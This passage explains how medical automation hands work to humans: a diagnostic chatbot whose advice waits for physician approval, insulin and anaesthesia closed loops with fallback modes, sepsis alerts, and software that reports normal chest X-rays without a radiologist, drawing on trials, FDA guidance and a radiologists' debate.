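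Another program writes a clinical note and a draft message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them. She then approves the message or arranges to contact the patient herself. She can do this whenever she is free, because the interview is already over.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews, also without being allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The chatbot's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians, according to an automated comparison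 with the correct answers. The reviewers approved the chatbot's message in 93.3% of scenarios, often after editing it. A review took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence that the chatbot is superior. Most physicians aren't used to interviewing patients by text while concealing what they think, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real practice. The reviewing physicians' edits failed to improve the quality of the chatbot's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Independent physicians thought the message had been edited inappropriately in 43.3%. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers lacked training and that they and the independent physicians may have had different clinical settings in mind. Waiting for a doctor allows time for a check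 but doesn't ensure that the check is good.

The important difference from a moving car is that the chatbot can suspend its task between the interview and the physician's review. If the physician is busy, the message stays unsent. In the meantime, the patient has no diagnosis, and nothing the chatbot has concluded affects her treatment. Vedadi and colleagues place their system at level I of the American Medical Association's scale of autonomy because a physician must review and approve its advice, although the chatbot conducts the entire interview alone.

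*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related arrangement with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care. This time the chatbot showed patients possible diagnoses, worded tentatively, to discuss with their own clinician, who received the transcript before the visit.

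A physician also watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, a patient seemed likely to come to harm. No physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks after the visit. That diagnosis was on the chatbot's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

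A medical conversation is closer to driving than reading an X-ray is, because a human can step in partway through. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, in which a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit replies or stop the chat and take over. As in a handover on the road, the task is under way and there is a time limit, but the doctor starts the takeover and can do so only because she is supervising. In ASHABot, an assistant for community health workers in India, the software triggers the human's involvement by sending questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. However, they receive a complete question and don't have to take over a conversation.

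Some patients can't safely wait, and for stroke the usual solution is to get the result to a doctor faster. Stroke software at Festor and colleagues' level 1 already does this, and the doctor who responds to its alert still receives the whole scan.

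## Automated insulin and anaesthesia, where a real-time takeover exists

A physician can review a chatbot's advice whenever she is free, because the advice has no effect until she approves it. If a machine that gives a drug by itself fails, the drug is already acting on the patient, so someone or something else has to take over the dosing within minutes or hours. In such a machine, which engineers call a closed loop, a sensor measures the patient, a controller sets the dose, a pump gives it, and the next measurement shows the effect.

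### A night with an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin raises glucose and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, while too much can lower glucose until the person loses consciousness. An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger doses for meals and high glucose readings.

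The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes how a sensor on the body sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes. The pump's algorithm predicts the wearer's glucose and adjusts the next small dose to bring it towards a set target. If the wearer rolls over in their sleep and the sensor's signal stops reaching the pump, the pump switches after 20 minutes without data to a limited mode, in which it gives no more than the basal rate programmed in advance. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. These rules come from a US Food and Drug Administration document on the device, republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy.

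In a handover, the car first alerts the driver and stops itself only if she doesn't respond. The pump goes to its fallback first, and the man can replace a broken sensor or dose by hand when he wakes up. Under the UN rules, a sleeping driver is a reason to start a handover, but an insulin loop has to work while its user sleeps.

The MiniMed 670G, an older Medtronic pump, had explicit time limits. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, which compared two insulins in that pump, gives its rules for leaving automatic mode. If the algorithm had dosed at its maximum for four hours, or its minimum for two and a half, the pump ran at a "safe basal" rate for 90 minutes and then returned control to the user. It also left automatic mode when glucose had stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

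These rules detect problems that no single reading could show. One high reading after dinner is normal, but four hours at the maximum dose suggests a problem such as a blocked tube or an infection. The pump can detect its own failure because it keeps measuring the results of its earlier doses.

### How often the loop stops

Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, tested the algorithm that Medtronic later sold in its MiniMed 780G pump. After a run-in of about two weeks, 157 people aged 14 to 75 used it for about 90 days, with no control group. The system was in automatic mode 94.9% of the time and left it 1.2 times per person per week. The commonest reasons were:

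- the user switched it off (0.3 times a week)
- the user had not calibrated the sensor against a finger-prick test (0.3)
- the sensor had expired (0.2)

About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, or roughly one every three weeks for each person.

Only some of these exits resemble a handover. A user who switches the system off is like a driver who takes the wheel without being asked. A missed calibration or an expired sensor is more like reaching the motorway exit where an automated drive has to end, because the system can predict it well in advance. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who left automatic mode 0.9 times a week. Users started 0.5 exits a week and the system started 0.4, so the system returned control about once every two and a half weeks.

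Exits from automatic mode used to be more frequent. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* recorded 8.4 a week in the first two weeks of using an earlier system and 4.2 a week after three months. In the comparison of the two insulins, the MiniMed 670G left automatic mode 1,194 times. High glucose caused 30% of these exits, doses stuck at the maximum or minimum 28%, and users' own decisions 15%. The pump's log didn't identify a reason for most of the rest.

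*Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* (Cordero, Dai and colleagues, 2023) covers a newer version whose sensor needs no calibration. Among 36,303 users in 26 countries, exits averaged 0.1 a day, or a little under one a week. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (Stimson, Strachan and colleagues, 2025) followed 353 patients at clinics in Edinburgh. The median user spent 99% of the time in automated mode, including 2%, or about half an hour a day, in the limited mode. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026), the median time in automated mode was still 98% after 12 months.

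These figures show that the loops rarely need help, but they are weaker evidence of how well people respond when help is needed. Carlson and colleagues recorded no severe low-glucose episodes or ketoacidosis during the 90 days, but they excluded people who had recently had either problem or who couldn't feel their glucose falling. Every participant also needed a caregiver in the same building at night, a second human fallback that many users lack. Cordero and colleagues, several of whom work for Medtronic, took their real-world data from an upload service that doesn't record such emergencies.

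The loop also leaves a difficult task to its user. People with a MiniMed 780G still have to announce their meals and give the insulin for them, as *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability* explains. Carlson and colleagues found the largest gains at night, when most people aren't eating. Time in the target range rose from 71.2% to 81.5% between midnight and 6 a.m., but only from 68.0% to 72.1% during the rest of the day.

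### What regulators expect of a fallback

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is the main American guidance on such devices. It covers machines that control a bodily quantity, such as glucose, blood pressure or oxygen, by giving or removing a drug, a gas or energy in response to a sensor. Software that only reads a scan is not covered because it delivers nothing to the patient.

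The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. It takes this definition from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop medical devices, which FDA recommends that makers follow for fallback modes, alarms and data logging. In one example, a sensor comes loose while a device is giving a drug. The device alerts the user and continues giving the drug at a predetermined rate. It should also show the user why it changed mode, how to fix the problem, how much of the drug the patient has received and how the patient's vital signs have changed.

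The drug history matters because earlier doses continue to act after the takeover. A driver who takes the wheel mainly needs to know what is on the road now, but a nurse who takes over an infusion knowing only the current reading could cause an overdose. Likewise, before the device resumes automatic dosing, it should prompt the user to enter any doses she gave in the meantime, so that the total stays within safe limits.

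FDA sets no fixed takeover time like the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. It asks each maker to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and then to verify that users can do what the fallback requires. This seems sensible, because a delay that is safe for a person at home with an insulin pump could kill a patient on an operating table.

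The guidance is not legally binding, but makers of insulin controllers must also follow rules that are. In December 2019 FDA created a regulatory class for software that calculates insulin doses and can work with different pumps and sensors. According to the text Innolitics reproduces, a maker must document that treatment stays safe when the connection between devices fails and when it returns.

### Anaesthesia and ventilators

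During an operation, an anaesthetist typically gives one drug for sleep, one for pain and one to relax the muscles. A closed-loop system can adjust the sleep drug, propofol, using the bispectral index. This is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. A higher number means the patient may be too lightly asleep.

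*Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (2024) randomly assigned 120 children at three centres, with an average age of about two and a half, to closed-loop control of propofol or to an anaesthetist who adjusted it by hand, with 60 in each group. The analysis excluded one child in the closed-loop group whose operation lasted less than half an hour. In the main phase of the anaesthetic, the bispectral index was between 40 and 60 for 79.9% of the time with the loop and 73.6% with manual control (p = 0.014). The children were too lightly asleep for a median of 5.3% of the time with the loop and 10.1% with manual control. The operations typically lasted about an hour and a half, so the loop's advantage amounts to a few minutes.

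*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* compared anaesthetists with an automated loop that controls all three drugs. The loop measures muscle relaxation from the twitches after four nerve stimulations. Patients having planned surgery were randomly assigned to the loop or to manual dosing, with 60 in each group. Sleep, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87.2% of the time with the loop and 65.2% with manual dosing, which met the trial's goal of showing that the loop was no worse. Adverse events affected 54 patients in the loop group and all 60 in the manual group, so the definition presumably included minor ones. The researchers developed the system themselves, and their main measure probably favoured it, because adequacy was judged partly from the same monitors that guide the loop's doses.

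Other results are less encouraging. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025), a randomised trial in burn surgery, software adjusted the painkiller remifentanil using a monitor designed to detect the body's response to pain. The bispectral index, a measure of how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, was on target for 37% of the time, compared with 43% under standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in both groups were too deeply asleep for about half the time, so automating the painkiller didn't solve the problem with the sleep drug. Two loops can also affect each other. Anaesthetics tend to lower blood pressure, for example, so a loop that controls them can affect one that controls blood pressure. The FDA asks makers to study such interactions.

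Festor and colleagues place automated anaesthesia at Level 2 because the anaesthetist supervises throughout and can take over at any point. Their typical Level 3 example in healthcare is a ventilator that weans a patient by itself, such as Dräger's SmartCare/PS. It returns the work of breathing to the patient step by step, lowering its support, checking how the patient copes, and then lowering it further or raising it again. Nurses and doctors are nearby and respond to alarms, but they don't have to watch every adjustment. A clinician still decides when to remove the breathing tube. That decision is closer to diagnosis than the earlier adjustments are, because it is a single judgement and is difficult to reverse.

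### How these machines meet the five conditions

| Condition for a handover | Insulin loop | Anaesthesia loop |
|---|---|---|
| The machine detects its limit | No sensor data, or hours at the maximum or minimum dose | Lost signal, or a dose at its maximum with too little effect |
| There is enough time | Usually minutes to hours | Sometimes only a minute or two, but an anaesthetist is present |
| The human can see the situation | Glucose readings, recent doses and a finger-prick test | Monitors, drug records and the patient |
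| A safe state exists | The preset basal rate | A preset infusion rate while the anaesthetist takes over |
| Failure shows soon | In later glucose readings | On the monitors, usually within minutes |

Both machines meet the conditions reasonably well. They keep measuring the quantity they control, so a bad dose shows up in later readings while there is still time to correct it. They also have a safe default, which is usually to keep delivering the drug at a preset rate. A car's default is to stop, but a patient without insulin becomes ill and a patient without anaesthetic wakes up during surgery. The preset rate is less precise than the loop, but it is familiar because it is the ordinary treatment the patient would otherwise have received.

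The first condition is the weakest. An insulin loop can detect a missing reading, but it may accept a wrong reading that looks plausible. The sensor in Cordero and colleagues' study differed from a reference measurement by about 11% on average. Users can check the sensor, though, and those in the clinical part of the study were told to do a finger-prick test whenever their symptoms didn't match it. The test gives the ground truth about a person's glucose at home, in about a minute, and costs very little.

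How often a machine has to measure depends on how quickly the patient could come to harm. Five minutes between readings is enough for glucose but would be far too long for oxygen levels in a patient who can't breathe. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025), a trial of automated fluids in 79 patients under anaesthesia, a cuff measured blood pressure every two and a half minutes. If blood pressure fell suddenly just after a measurement, the cuff might not detect it until the next one.

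### When an alarm stays silent

A closed loop can also hide the cause of the symptom it controls. Suppose a patient starts bleeding internally after an operation while a machine keeps his blood pressure steady with a drug. As he loses blood, the machine gives more of the drug and the pressure on the monitor stays normal. The machine is controlling his blood pressure correctly, but nobody has diagnosed the bleeding, because the fall in pressure that would have set off an alarm never appeared. The FDA warns of this danger and recommends that such devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

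Hospital software that watches for sepsis typically recalculates a score from each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood tests, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. This diagnostic task looks more like driving than reading an X-ray does. The software measures repeatedly as the patient's condition changes, and staff have to respond quickly because delayed treatment can be fatal. However, the software isn't treating the patient, so it has no control to hand over. Staff who respond to an alert take a new action for a patient they were already responsible for.

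The sepsis software's errors are also harder to detect than a pump's. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis, and the software alerts staff to 60% of those 50 and wrongly to 10% of the others.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts staff | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Software stays silent | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 people taking a test, the false alarms would soon be noticed, but the misses, here 20 among 875, would not. Silence could even do harm by reassuring a nurse who would otherwise have called a doctor. FDA describes a similar risk with closed loops, where users who trust the automation may monitor it less carefully.

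The missed patients would probably become visibly ill within hours or days, much sooner than a patient with a missed early cancer. But staff would learn that the software had failed only if somebody compared the final diagnoses with the record of alerts. That comparison is imperfect because no single test can establish whether a patient had sepsis, and early treatment after an alert may have prevented the illness the alert predicted.

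Monitoring therefore lies between control and judgement. It follows a changing patient and can require an urgent response, as a closed loop does, but it also produces a judgement, as a scan reading does, and its own measurements may never reveal the errors in that judgement. A hospital would have to audit the cases without alerts as well as those with them to learn how many patients its sepsis software had missed.

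## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Many of these images show nothing wrong, so software that could find the normal ones and report them by itself would save radiologists a lot of routine work.

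ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is meant to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It was the first product to obtain a European CE mark in risk class IIb for reporting chest X-rays autonomously, which allows its maker to sell it throughout the European Economic Area. The Swedish medical imaging company Sectra announced in April that it had bought Oxipit (Sectra, 2026). ChestLink is the best-known program that might count as "conditional" automation in diagnosis, because it works alone on some X-rays and leaves the rest to a human.

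### How ChestLink clears an X-ray

The program sorts X-rays into two groups, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie calls "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal". It writes the final report for each high-confidence normal X-ray, and no radiologist looks at the image. All other X-rays, including most of the normal ones, stay on the radiologist's worklist. For these, Oxipit can also supply a preliminary report or a heat map of suspicious areas if the hospital wants them.

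*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by Louis Plesner's research team in Denmark, shows how to set the threshold that separates the two groups. The researchers adapted another commercial program to give each X-ray a probability of being "remarkable", meaning that it showed something other than the minor findings on a predefined list. They then calculated how many unremarkable X-rays the program would clear at different levels of sensitivity.

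The hypothetical software that read the coughing man's X-ray flagged an image as suspicious if it scored above 0.50. A program that reports without a radiologist needs a much lower threshold, perhaps 0.10. It would then refer an X-ray scoring 0.15 to a radiologist, although the X-ray is probably normal, and report only those below 0.10 as normal.

### A referral without a time limit

When ChestLink refers a case, the radiologist receives the whole X-ray, as she would have before the hospital bought the software. The software never hands her a task that is under way. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, Oxipit connected ChestLink to the radiologists' existing worklist, where X-rays that the software hasn't cleared can move up the queue.

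Radiologists don't have to respond to an alarm or meet a ten-second limit. In a Singapore hospital that was testing a different program, they approved their reports on average almost 14 hours after the software produced its result. The delay doesn't make the X-ray harder to read, but the patient may get sicker in the meantime.

ChestLink meets three of the five conditions for a handover almost automatically: there is time, the radiologist can see everything the software used, and leaving an X-ray unread is safe unless the case is urgent. It is much harder for the software to meet the other two, which require it to detect its own limits and its failures to be immediately apparent.

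The doctor who ordered the X-ray comes closest to being able to take over. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose for Britain, she could ask a radiologist to read an X-ray that the software has cleared. But something about the patient would have to make her suspicious, because the software has reported the X-ray as normal.

### What a strict threshold achieves

The best-known test of ChestLink, reported in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), used X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Without knowing the software's results, two chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal, with a third settling disagreements.

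| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Software clears as normal | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The program's sensitivity was 99.1%, and it referred 616 of the 617 X-rays with critical findings. This high sensitivity came with a specificity of only 28%. The program would have cleared 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total, and 10 of those, or one in 13, were abnormal. That share was high even though the program missed fewer than one abnormal X-ray in a hundred, because 72% of these hospital patients had something abnormal on their X-ray, so there were few normal ones to clear.

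Radiologists missed more abnormal X-rays than the software did. Their original reports had identified only 72.3% of them, according to a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. A busy radiologist may leave out a minor, long-standing change that researchers would record, so this figure doesn't mean that radiologists overlooked important disease in more than a quarter of the abnormal cases.

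The share of X-rays cleared depends on the patients. Among outpatients, who are usually healthier, it rose to 11.6% (Radiological Society of North America, 2023).

In Plesner's 2024 study, the program could clear 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of remarkable ones. Loosening the threshold raised these figures to 47.1% and 1%, then to 52.7% and 2%. The rounded numbers below apply these percentages to a hypothetical hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays, half of them remarkable.

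| Share of remarkable X-rays missed | Correctly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Errors among all cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 123 | 0.5 | 1 in 246 |
| 1% | 236 | 5 | 1 in 48 |
| 2% | 264 | 10 | 1 in 27 |

Moving from the first row to the second clears another 113 normal X-rays and adds 4 or 5 misses, while moving from the second to the third clears only 28 more and adds 5 misses. A hospital that wants to reduce its workload has some reason to make the first change but much less reason to make the second. Leiden has been experimenting with a slightly lower sensitivity for this purpose.

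Leiden takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, and before the software arrived, a radiologist or trainee spent three to four minutes on each. Oxipit reports that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them. If normal X-rays took as long to read as the others, the hospital would save about 35 to 80 minutes a day. Normal X-rays are probably quicker to read, so the share of reading time saved is likely to be smaller than the share of X-rays cleared.

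Taking normal X-rays off radiologists' lists could also weaken their skills. Nash and colleagues point out that regularly seeing normal X-rays helps radiologists stay confident about calling an image normal. If they see only the harder cases, they may get more tired and their judgement of what counts as abnormal may shift. Trainees would also see fewer normal images. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping a random selection of normal X-rays on the radiologists' lists, which would use up some of the time saved.

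### Results from practice

Few hospitals have published results from letting software report chest X-rays alone. According to Oxipit's case study, Leiden validated ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital hasn't moved to fully autonomous reporting because, the case study says, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act still require a physician to validate a result before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal in Britain because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report.

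Oxipit has installed ChestLink at a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, for routine check-ups of drivers, employees and people going to work abroad. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* gives no results. The German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit after comparing three companies' software on more than 700 cases. It plans to use the software to detect disease, sort the queue and draft reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*. The article doesn't mention clearing X-rays without a radiologist.

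Larger numbers come from other programs. Vasilev and colleagues collected 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The table combines five of these studies with a Finnish study of primary care patients, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022).

| Who had the X-rays | Number of X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by software | Abnormal X-rays missed | Errors among cleared |
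|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital patients | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Finnish primary care patients | 9,579 | 52% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Moscow check-ups | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Migrants at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
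| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 0.1% |

A program can look poor in one of the last two columns and good in the other. The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in a thousand of its normal reports was wrong. Calling every X-ray in that population normal would have been right 99.7% of the time. As in the invented test of 1,000 people, the low error rate is due more to the rarity of abnormal X-rays than to the software.

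The rows are not strictly comparable, since the researchers defined "abnormal" in different ways. Nash and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that one considered normal for an old person with chronic lung disease may worry a doctor if the patient were young. The Finnish program's nine misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in shadowing and one small collection of fluid, some of which might not have counted as errors under another study's definition.

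The Moscow figures come from the most realistic test, because the software worked on the city's continuous flow of preventive X-rays. They also need the most caution. They show no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any program. The zero may come from rounding, because Vasilev and colleagues calculated many of the review's counts from published percentages, or from the way the original researchers classified flagged X-rays. The 45% rate of abnormal X-rays also looks high for check-ups, since the review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Vasilev led both the Moscow study and the review.

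In its published summary, Vasilev's team reported clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of X-rays and said the next step should be to change the regulations to make autonomous use legitimate. The team also calculated that the arrangement cut costs by 43.7% over five months. The review rates the certainty of the evidence from all 11 studies as low, although it concludes that the software is ready for clinical use.

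### Errors with a confident score

Referral by threshold protects patients only from errors that the software flags as possible. The coughing man's X-ray scored 0.05 when a rib hid part of the shadow, so it would not go to a radiologist even at the strict threshold of 0.10. ChestLink likewise cleared ten abnormal X-rays in Denmark without flagging them as possibly abnormal.

A stricter threshold would reduce the number of such errors but can't remove them, because the program's score is based on the image's appearance. Information about the patient's clinical situation might help. In the 2024 study, the AI's mistakes were, on average, potentially more serious than the radiologists'. Plesner suggested this was likely because radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's clinical situation and the AI does not, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest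 x-rays?*.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reported that the AI's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than the radiologists', but the comparison depends on the AI's threshold. The radiologists' reports identified 87.2% of remarkable X-rays. When the researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity, it made more critical misses than the radiologists did. A hospital that clears X-rays autonomously would choose a much higher sensitivity, so the AI would miss fewer patients, but those it did miss might be quite ill.

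Radiologists and software both make confident errors, but hospitals discover them in different ways. Departments normally audit discrepancies, such as when a second radiologist disagrees with an earlier report. Nash and colleagues observe that this check disappears when no radiologist has read the image. They don't expect voluntary reports of harm to fill the gap, because staff report few problems with medical devices. Instead, they propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared.

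The sample of reread X-rays would have to be large. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, of which ChestLink might clear 4,000. Suppose one in 200 of those is cleared wrongly, roughly the Finnish rate, and radiologists reread 5% of them, or 200 X-rays. They would find one error a year on average, and none in more than a third of years. If the error rate tripled, they would find three on average, and a year with one or two errors would be consistent with either rate. Rereading half of the cleared X-rays would give a much better estimate but would use up half of the saving. The radiologists would also miss some errors when rereading.

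In their review, Vasilev and colleagues favour having two independent AI products read every X-ray, with a radiologist reading any that either product finds abnormal. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of the cost. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors completely, which seems optimistic. A shadow behind a rib is hard for any program to see, and two programs that learned from similar images could easily make the same mistake. They could therefore both miss more than the one abnormal X-ray in 10,000 expected if each missed one in a hundred for unrelated reasons.

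### Deciding in advance what to delegate

Besides relying on a score, a hospital can write down criteria for the patients and images that the software may report alone, and send everyone else to a radiologist from the start. Sectra's *Q&A* (2026) similarly describes autonomous AI as software for "specific, well-defined cases when strict safety criteria are met".

People can inspect criteria of this kind beforehand, argue about them and change them after an error. The criteria can also use facts that an image doesn't contain. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A hospital could exclude such patients, along with those who have recently had an operation, whose X-rays may show changes that are expected after surgery. A radiologist would then read these patients' X-rays whatever score the software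 gave them.

Each exclusion reduces the number of X-rays the software can clear, and the patients most likely to have a missed cancer are also among those most often sent for a chest X-ray. The exclusions also depend on what the doctor writes on the request form. If she writes only "chest pain?" and leaves out the patient's weight loss, the software has no basis for excluding the patient.

The physician Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar argue for a broader separation of roles in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises. They think that radiologists who work alongside AI on the same image often either ignore it or rely on it too much, and that several recent studies have failed to find the expected benefit from combining the two. They propose three arrangements:

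- AI prepares a case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image
- the radiologist interprets the image first, and AI writes the report and suggests follow-up
- AI handles some cases entirely, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest

ChestLink fits the last arrangement. A hospital could also switch between arrangements, such as letting AI review chest X-rays first at night and having radiologists read them first when they are teaching. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot projects with published results before hospitals adopt any of this, and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use in addition to the FDA's safety review.

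Separating the software's role from the radiologist's keeps radiologists from relying too much on AI results, because they never see them. It doesn't prevent the software's confident errors, which no one sees. The argument for separation is therefore strongest where the software's errors are rare and mild, and a hospital can find out whether this is true only by checking the cases it has delegated to the software.

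### The debate among radiologists

American radiologists' organisations have opposed autonomous clearing for some time. In 2020, after a workshop on AI in imaging, the American College of Radiology and the RSNA wrote to the FDA, asking it to wait until supervised AI was in wider use before allowing autonomous AI. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that their request covered software that identifies normal examinations. Their main concern was that algorithms often worked badly on patients and equipment unlike those in their training data, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor them over time. Oakes's *Radiologists to FDA* (2020) reports that they also asked for testing on data from several sites and for labels listing the equipment on which each program works.

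The two organisations did support one kind of autonomous AI, software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons. This is consistent with their position on clearing X-rays. Such software adds findings to a radiologist's report, so an error usually means an unnecessary test or a missed finding that the radiologist would have overlooked anyway. When software clears an X-ray, no radiologist looks for what it missed.

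In December 2025, two University of Pennsylvania radiologists debated at the RSNA's annual meeting whether AI is ready to read chest X-rays autonomously. Saurabh Jha argued for autonomy. He said the chest X-ray has become so common that it is now a data point for managing a patient's illness, like a white blood cell count, which a pathologist doesn't recheck after a machine has measured it. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes his proposal for portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside. The AI would report on the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse a lung. Jha asked why anyone would use AI if a radiologist had to check every X-ray.

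Warren Gefter called total autonomy a "pipe dream for the foreseeable future", as Klenske (2025) reported in the meeting's *Daily Bulletin*. He said current AI lacks the reasoning and understanding of context that a difficult X-ray requires. In one of his examples, AI mistakenly reported an artificial hip on a chest image. He also said hospitals would need to monitor the AI continuously to detect a decline in performance, and that no adequate method for this exists.

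Jha's comparison works better for some X-rays than others. When a doctor orders a bedside X-ray to check that a feeding tube is in the right place, she has one question, and the next X-ray or the patient's condition will often reveal an error. A general practitioner who sends a man with a cough for an X-ray doesn't know what she is looking for and may not order another one for months. A laboratory can also regularly test a blood counter with samples of known contents. A radiology department could do something similar with old X-rays, but these wouldn't show whether the software works for the patients coming in that week.

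Gefter and Jha disagreed less than the format suggested, and mainly about X-rays that show abnormalities. Gefter accepted that AI does well at finding X-rays that are normal or need no action. He wanted AI to read the cases in which it had high certainty and pass the others to radiologists, which is more or less what ChestLink does.

An impromptu audience poll at the session suggested that wide-ranging autonomy could be 20 years away. In a separate informal poll of *Daily Bulletin* readers, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*). Neither poll was specifically about clearing normal X-rays, and a vote on that might have been closer.

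### Signing off a machine's draft

For most X-rays, Gefter proposes instead that AI draft the report and a radiologist review and sign it. His case depends on the two making different kinds of mistakes, so that each can catch the other's. But this works only if the radiologist examines the image as carefully as she would without a draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, could make her less careful.

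Evidence suggests that AI drafts save time without obviously harming the reports. In a prospective trial with 22 radiologists and nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, the drafts cut average reading time from about 189 seconds to 160, and the quality of the final reports didn't differ significantly. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the RSNA debate, described the trial to the RSNA. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found an 18.3% reduction in reading time and better reports in a study of 296 patients at several hospitals.

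The radiologists may have saved this time by typing less, which is harmless, or by spending less time looking at the X-rays. Average quality scores might not reveal the difference, because most drafts contain no serious error for the radiologist to catch. An experiment would have to insert known errors into the drafts and count how many the radiologists left in the reports they signed.

Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-drafted reports contain an unsupported statement, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that doesn't exist. When she compared four programs, the figure ranged from 5% to 55%. In another study, chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI reports unchanged. Hong warned that correcting a draft can take as long as writing a report from scratch.

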